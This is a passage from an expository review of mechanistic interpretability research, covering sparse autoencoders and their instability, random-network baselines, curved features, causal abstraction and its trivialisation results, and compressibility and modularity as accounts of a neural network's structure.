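Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can fit many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real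 networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a layer has more features than neurons, most neurons will respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have to look for the feature directions instead. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list z, and tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

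Training adjusts these weights and biases to minimise the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. Researchers fix its length at 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without making z sparser, by making the entries of z smaller and the columns longer. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries of z.

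Researchers call each entry of z a latent, a term that doesn't assume the entry matches a feature of the network. To find out what a latent responds to, they collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model write a description. The objective rewards sparse, accurate reconstructions of activations but doesn't measure how the network uses those activations, so experiments are needed to determine whether latents are the network's own variables.

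### Changing the size of the dictionary

If a network has one true list of features, a sufficiently large autoencoder should find it, and enlarging the autoencoder further should change little. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and on two autoencoders for the larger model Gemma 2 2B.

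Researchers moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error because they carried information the smaller autoencoder had been missing. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768 latents. Others increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured.

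Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a large autoencoder are made of parts. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions that one of the GPT-2 autoencoders had learned. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

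The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a network represents colour and shape, and that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each needs both to describe a blue square, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A larger autoencoder has room for a "blue square" latent that points halfway between the two directions. This latent alone can reconstruct the same activations with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

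A defender of features can attribute these results to the autoencoder's limitations. The blue square example assumes that the network has separate features for colour and shape, which the autoencoder fails to isolate. The decomposition is also incomplete, since the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part may include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

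### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed and changed only the random starting weights. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents of one with those of the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

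Only 42% of latents were shared between autoencoders. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, so the unmatched latents were not all noise.

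The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders that use the penalty written above than between TopK autoencoders, and more overlap after longer training. Earlier studies matched over 90% of latents in smaller autoencoders that used this type of penalty.

The best defence on this point is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents reappeared in almost every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments.

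The unstable latents also occupied much the same subspace from run to run. Any two perpendicular axes describe a plane equally well, so two runs can find the same plane but different axes. But the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found have an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole activation space, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. The finding about stable latents is the more convincing part of the defence, but it supports treating only a core of repeatable features as individual units.

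Agreement between runs does not prove that the features are right, since every run could produce the same wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Real features may be easier to find than random directions, but good reconstruction does not prove that an autoencoder has found them.

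### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method also finds features in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the latent was active.

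The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so the method does not give everything a high score. Random networks probably score well because they still pass on which word they have received. A latent can therefore be easy to describe even though the network did not learn it. For example, one latent from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators.

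Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. In trained models this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features, while latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Autoencoders therefore do find different features in trained and random networks, but the usual score does not reflect the difference.

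Even if changing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, this does not show that the autoencoder has found the variable the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, against 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90. However, one of the restricted versions still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning.

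### The strong feature hypothesis

These experiments concern one tool, and another might do better. In 2024, Smith objected to the idea that a perfect list of features would be enough. The strong feature hypothesis, as Smith calls it, holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, each with its own meaning. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and people could check a model's safety by going through the list. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but points out that no number of such examples shows that they represent everything this way.

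The main argument uses Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and tacitly if it merely behaves in the right way. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because it searched many continuations and that move came out better on average. The preference is explicit, but there may be no variable that holds the reason for it. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a network that looked up an explicit rule would still need a way to apply it, and a second rule for applying the first would also need a way to be applied.

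A model might pursue a goal without having a feature for it, which matters for safety. Bacteria, for example, behave in ways that spread their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal.

One reply is that much useful work needs only the weaker claim. Someone who finds a direction for deception has learned something important, even if the list is otherwise incomplete. Smith agrees and does not object to looking for examples of worrying features, only to treating the absence of such a feature as a guarantee.

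### Features that do not add up

Sparse autoencoders assume that a layer's activations are the sum of its features. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, argues that this does not follow from the network's ability to read each feature along a direction. This problem would remain even if every feature were a direction with a clear meaning.

Bushnaq's example has a thousand animals and fifty attributes, but one animal and two attributes are enough here. Let "large" be the direction (1, 0), "furry" be (0, 1), and "bear" be (0.8, 0.6). When a text mentions a bear, the activations are (0.8, 0.6). A circuit for size reads 0.8 along "large", and a circuit that stores facts about bears reads 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 along "bear". All three variables are in use, with values of 0.8 for "large", 0.6 for "furry" and 1 for "bear". Multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives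 (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activations. Halving the values corrects the sum, but then none of them matches what a circuit reads.

An autoencoder therefore has to list either animals or attributes. If it lists only animals, the circuit for size appears to depend on a thousand animals. If it lists only attributes, a circuit that stores a fact about bears appears to depend on all fifty attributes.

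One objection is that "bear" is then just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real features. But the network has a circuit that responds to that particular bundle, and the circuit is hard to recognise in a description that leaves the bundle out. The example is a thought experiment, and how often trained networks work this way is an open question. It undermines the assumption that a single list of features can work for every circuit in a layer, but not the idea of a feature itself.

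### Curved features

Networks represent some variables as positions on a circle rather than along a line. The network that learned addition modulo 113 placed each number on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

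The interpretability company Goodfire centres its research on such shapes. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small model that predicts the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

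In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire team studied how autoencoders represent curves in activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, the same few latents would span the small subspace that contains a curve and be active all along it. Instead, the autoencoders spread each curve over many overlapping latents, most of which responded to only part of it. For calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit and others the decade. In another case, Goodfire found words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". None of the labels on the 23 latents that rebuild this arrangement, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", mentions rhyme.

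This is a criticism of single directions, but it also helps defend features. If several sets of latents can cover one curve equally well, we should expect different random seeds to give different sets. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves, including a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, by grouping latents that are active together. They call this grouping a workaround until better tools exist.

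Curves need testing as much as directions do. A researcher usually draws a smooth curve through the activations for a few values, so the parts of the curve between them may not represent anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations around this circle in an early layer changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly between days.

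If the circle represented continuous time, the activations for late Monday should lie much of the way towards those for Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Moving the activations halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing in between.

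The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven separate states in a ring, contrary to the 2024 paper's suggestion that it represents time continuously. The car example is unaffected, because the car's in-between positions occur in real images and produce sensible predictions. But a neat shape alone does not establish that a network represents a continuous variable.

### What a list of variables leaves out

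A list of a network's features does not include the computation that acts on them, whether the features are directions, curves or clusters. In the modular-addition network, changing two signs in the formulas would give a − b instead of a + b from the same sines and cosines. Adding the answer to the list would distinguish the network that adds from the one that subtracts, but it would not show whether a network used trigonometry or a stored table to get its answer.

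Smith makes a similar point about language. Saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature only postpones the explanation. The feature might depend on the alphabet alone, or on grammar as well, and these would be very different mechanisms.

Goodfire accepts that representation is only half of what needs explaining, and compares features to a program's data structures, which are no use without operations. Some researchers have started from the operations instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. In the toy network with three features in a plane, it would aim to find three parts, each holding the weights for one feature, so that removing a part has little effect on inputs where its feature is absent. Bushnaq also recommends finding the circuits first and then seeing which directions they read from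 and write to. On this approach, a direction counts as a variable of the network only if some computation uses it.

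## Structure as an algorithm the network carries out

An algorithm includes operations as well as variables, so many researchers take a network's internal structure to be the algorithm it carries out. On this view, the network that learned addition modulo 113 has a structure that a stored table lacks. It is hard to say when a network carries out one algorithm rather than another with the same outputs.

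### Circuits and their interpretations

Researchers often look for the algorithm in a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as any part of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, researchers run it without the rest of the network and measure its circuit error, the proportion of inputs for which its output differs from the full network's.

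A circuit with no error shows where a computation could take place. To identify the computation, researchers also need an interpretation, which maps the neurons' activations to the variables of an algorithm. For example, they can interpret a neuron as an AND gate if it is strongly active exactly when two inputs are both 1.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. The second approach needs a precise account of what it means for an algorithm to match a network, and causal abstraction is the most developed one.

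### Matching interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule and fix its value. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers in two steps:

S = a + b,

Y = S + c.

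For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and Y is 6. If someone sets S to 9 and leaves everything else alone, Y becomes 12.

A network is also a causal model, with one variable for each neuron. An alignment links the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and a map from the group's activations to the variable's values. It ignores any neurons left over. Together the maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. Write ω(i) for the algorithm's counterpart of an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

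τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart. It then makes no difference whether we change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), then S is 9 in the algorithm's source run, and inserting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If one neuron in the network holds S, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should also give 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the neuron has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that it also carries c. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps, over many pairs of inputs, for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

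Trained networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons,

h₁ = 2S + c, h₂ = S + 2c,

and the output is (h₁ + h₂)/3. In the base run both neurons are at 9 and the output is 6. In the source run they are at 24 and 21, and the output is 15. Copying only h₁ gives (24 + 9)/3 = 11, and copying only h₂ gives (9 + 21)/3 = 10, so neither neuron is S. But (2h₁ − h₂)/3 equals S, and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 equals c. A researcher can convert the base activations into these two coordinates, replace the first with 9, and convert back. The neurons are then at 21 and 15, and the output is 12.

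This reversible conversion is called an alignment map. The standard way to find one is distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

The best-known success is on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that researchers could not locate the two intermediate results in separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but that rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

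A network can also pass the test too easily. In a variant of the addition example, the hidden layer just copies a, b and c, and the output neuron adds all three at once. The numbers a + b, a − b and c describe the hidden layer completely, and for the base input they are 3, −1 and 3. Replacing the first with 9 and converting back gives 4, 5 and 3 for a, b and c, so the output is 12. The network passes the test for S although none of its neurons computes a + b, because the alignment map does that addition. It would also pass for an algorithm that adds b and c first.

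### Putnam's rock

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before interpretability was a field. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam concluded that a theory of mind cannot rest on which computations a system implements, because on his argument even a rock implements every automaton without inputs. For example, a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Its physical states during the seven minutes therefore fall into seven sets, s₁ to s₇, with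 no overlap. If "a" means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" means being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through the sequence abababa, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Chalmers replies that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, it must move to one that counts as B, however it got there. Slightly different surroundings at 12:03 could have pushed the rock into a state outside Putnam's sets. Most automata also have states that a given run never reaches, and Putnam's mapping doesn't cover them.

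However, Chalmers shows that a fairly simple system can meet these requirements. It needs a clock, which reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings stand for the states that the run never reaches. Any system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. A device that always outputs 0, fitted with a dial and such a record, would implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and outputs 0 either way.

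To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the automaton's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to its own physical region, and the regions must be able to vary independently. A system could still satisfy these conditions trivially, but only if every part recorded the states of all the others. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, which no realistic system could do. Chalmers concedes that an imaginary system could, and suggests that a further condition might exclude it, such as requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

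In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states the automaton goes through in one run. A trace is not enough for interpretability, which also has to cover untried inputs.

Interchange interventions meet Chalmers's first demand, because they put a network into states it would not otherwise have reached and show what happens next. The demand for separate regions is harder to meet because, although neurons are separate parts, the variables of trained networks are usually spread across them. This is why researchers need alignment maps. Chalmers warned that if arbitrary global mappings can define the parts, requiring a system to have parts no longer rules anything out.

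### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem of this kind for neural networks. If an alignment map may be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, with no errors on interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
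2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The map's freedom comes from the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can look up anything about that input, including the value of S. If every output has some activations that produce it, the map can turn the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to encode the inputs and produce the outputs.

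Not every network meets these assumptions. For example, if a hidden layer keeps only a and b + c, then (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same activations, and no map can recover S from them. But Sutter and colleagues show that in transformers with random weights, different inputs almost surely produce different activations if the activations are exact real numbers, and they argue that the assumptions hold well enough in practice.

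The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, starting with the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, accuracy for the two intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores these variables. With more powerful, non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

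One algorithm, which copies the first object and then does everything else in a single step, did not fit the network. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the maps were too weak to use the network's information about the first object. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore applies to maps that are possible in principle, and the maps people can train are more limited.

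The second set of experiments used language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply the name Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

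The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they do not solve the task, so the evidence here is purely experimental. It is still damaging, because a test that random networks pass cannot show that a trained network has learned an algorithm. Linear maps did better by this standard. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the largest model's own performance, which began to improve around training step 3,000, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

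### Counting the explanations of a small network

Many explanations can pass even much stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 with no error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

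The interpretations differ in their intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these use different logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways altogether.

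When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. When the search started from algorithms instead, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

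These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The XOR network has nine neurons, including inputs and output, and 18 connections, so its 85 circuits must share many parts. Two circuits are counted separately even if they differ by only one idle connection. Apart from added noise, XOR has just four distinct inputs, so few cases can reveal a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

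But overlapping circuits do not explain how two different algorithms can both match one network perfectly. Large language models perform many tasks, so fewer explanations may fit them than fit these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why, which nobody has done so far.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, to which the 2025 theorem does not apply. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They report that, as of 2025, nobody had found a variable in a pretrained language model that only a non-linear map could reveal, although small recurrent networks do contain such variables. But someone who allows only linear maps is assuming that features are linear, and so has decided how a network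 represents its variables before asking which algorithm uses them.

Linear maps can also create matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). They then imagine a normal English model with one extra neuron, which records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

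A linear map can still use it, as a small example shows. Let g be the extra neuron's activation, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. A linear map can describe the layer by g and d = n − g instead. For "man", g is −1 and d is 0. Copying g = 1 from "woman" while keeping d at 0 changes n to g + d = 1, and the model produces a plural verb. Gender appears to control the verb only because, in these coordinates, changing g while holding d fixed also changes n.

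Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can build such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender rule in Pythia 1B, a real model with no added neuron, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

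Their second case tests whether Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map achieved this reliably, but it relied on two directions that the model barely seems to need, since removing them lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence against a match between the algorithm and the network, though not conclusive, because a network can compensate for parts that researchers remove. The team could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as part of an addition algorithm.

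Diagnosing a parasite also requires a prior judgement, which for the gender rule is that a competent model of English would not let gender decide the number of a verb. Few would dispute this, but researchers will often have no such expectation about an unfamiliar computation, so a geometric check is more useful there. In both parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. In ordinary number agreement between subjects and verbs, the two directions lined up.

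Two other papers look for restrictions beyond linearity. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction survives any reversible change of the network's variables, so agreement under interventions does not determine where a variable is. The paper turns to alignments that tie each concept to its own block of variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends separate blocks, along with penalties for maps that omit a real causal influence and tests that change several variables at once. Even so, according to the paper, a sufficiently complex map can still pass. Requiring separate blocks is close to what Chalmers required of physical systems, and it presupposes that the network divides into parts.

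### Testing on new inputs and preferring simplicity

Requiring the map to generalise assumes less. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, its accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names, while the algorithm's variable concerns only their order. Researchers can therefore work out from the algorithm which new inputs to try, without a theory of how networks store information.

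The choice of new inputs matters, however. Non-linear maps on random networks passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, and the linear maps behind the parasite features also worked on held-out examples. Failure to generalise is a good reason to reject a match, but passing one such test is not enough to accept it. A more defensible claim is that an algorithm matches a network under a stated class of maps and on stated kinds of new input, and that the same procedure fails on an untrained copy.

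The remaining proposal is to prefer simple maps. It fits the language-model results, where maps with one or two layers matched the algorithm only later in training, and the untrained model needed a deeper one. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about complex probes and never settled it.

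Preferring simple algorithms raises a similar question. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a perfect match can be useless. Suppose a network follows the hierarchical equality algorithm, except that it wrongly treats one pair of objects as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, but judged against that algorithm, the network would never make a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may explain more because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair.

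That is a good reason to accept a slightly worse match, but we still need a way to measure simplicity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that counting parts is enough, and ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

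## Structure as short description, modules and programs

One way to measure simplicity is to count the bits it takes to write something down. This suggests another definition of structure, in which a network is structured if it has a short description. In two related definitions, a network is structured if its weights divide into parts with separate jobs, or if it runs a program built from small steps. For the network that adds modulo 113, the description length is a single number, a list of modules would show which weights work together, and the program would show which operations the network performs and in what order.

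### Fewer bits than the table

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A system has structure to the extent that the process generating its observations takes fewer bits to describe than the observations themselves. Their example is an ideal pendulum, whose equation of motion and starting conditions are enough to reproduce a full record of its position over time.

Addition modulo 113 shows how much shorter a program can be than a table of its outputs. The full table has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, and the whole table takes roughly 87,000 bits. The Python expression (a+b)%113 gives the same answers in nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character. The trigonometric method takes a few lines of code, which would be 1,600 bits at 200 characters.

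Most tables of this size allow no such saving. Each description can stand for only one table, and there are over 500 times as many tables as there are descriptions at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Something can therefore lack structure in this sense, which any useful notion of structure must allow.

Compressibility is less useful for telling mechanisms apart. A stored table and the trigonometric method give the same outputs, so they are equally compressible when only the outputs are described. Distinguishing them requires a description of what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do this with the "ur-explanation", an idealised explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's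 activations at each layer. The expression (a+b)%113 predicts every output of the trigonometric network but none of the cosines it computes, so it is a poor explanation of that network.

They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. Similarly, it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted a network's activations layer after layer without being roughly right. This is a fair reason to think that a roughly right explanation exists, but not that there is only one. Several explanations could predict equally well. For example, Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of error-free interpretations of one small network.

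### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. Python has a symbol for remainders, and a language without one would need a longer expression. A language could even use a single character to stand for a particular random table.

The standard reply is a theorem about general-purpose programming languages. If L₁(x) and L₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in two such languages, then

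L₁(x) ≤ L₂(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. The constant c doesn't depend on x. Suppose it is 10,000 bits in both directions. Changing the language could then lengthen the 72-bit formula to at most 10,072 bits, and could shorten an incompressible table of 87,000 bits to no less than 77,000. The difference between them survives. But if two explanations of a network are 500 and 700 bits long, a change of language could easily reverse their order. The theorem therefore helps to distinguish order from randomness, but it rarely helps to choose between two good explanations.

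There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description, so although finding a short one shows that the structure exists, failing to find one shows very little.

The length of a description also depends on its precision. It takes about 10 bits to record a number between 0 and 1 to three decimal places and about 20 bits for six, so doubling the number of decimal places doubles the length of a list of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating how much error they allow and how the description grows as they allow less.

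### Short enough for people

A zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that explanations are compressions that help people understand. Which compressions help depends on what the reader already knows and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

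Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that such explanations exist the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, it holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both forms would be false if models relied heavily on alien concepts, which no explanation could convey to people. They present the principle as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it, but they say that a convincing case against even the weak form should make interpretability researchers consider changing direction.

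They suggest that the length of a readable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights, and should not grow with the number of possible inputs. Slower growth may not be enough to keep an explanation readable. For a network with n = 10 billion weights, a description of √n symbols would have 100,000 symbols, about as many as a very short book, but one of n/log₂ n symbols, which also grows more slowly than n, would have about 300 million.

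### Groups of neurons

Engineers usually make a large system understandable by dividing it into modules they can study one at a time. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in neural networks. They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, and searched for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

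Their measure, the normalised cut, is the total strength of the connections that leave a group divided by the total strength of all connections at the group's neurons, summed over all groups. Lower values mean clearer groups. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂. The connections x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₂ have strength 5, while x₁–h₂ and x₂–h₁ have strength 1. The connections at each neuron add up to 6, so the group of x₁ and h₁ has a total of 12, of which 2 leaves the group. The other group is the same, so the normalised cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33. If all four connections had strength 3, the normalised cut would be 6/12 + 6/12 = 1.

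Filan and colleagues found that trained networks typically formed clearer groups than randomly initialized networks, and often clearer groups than networks with the same weights shuffled. Training can therefore produce modules of this kind, but the measure does not show what any group does.

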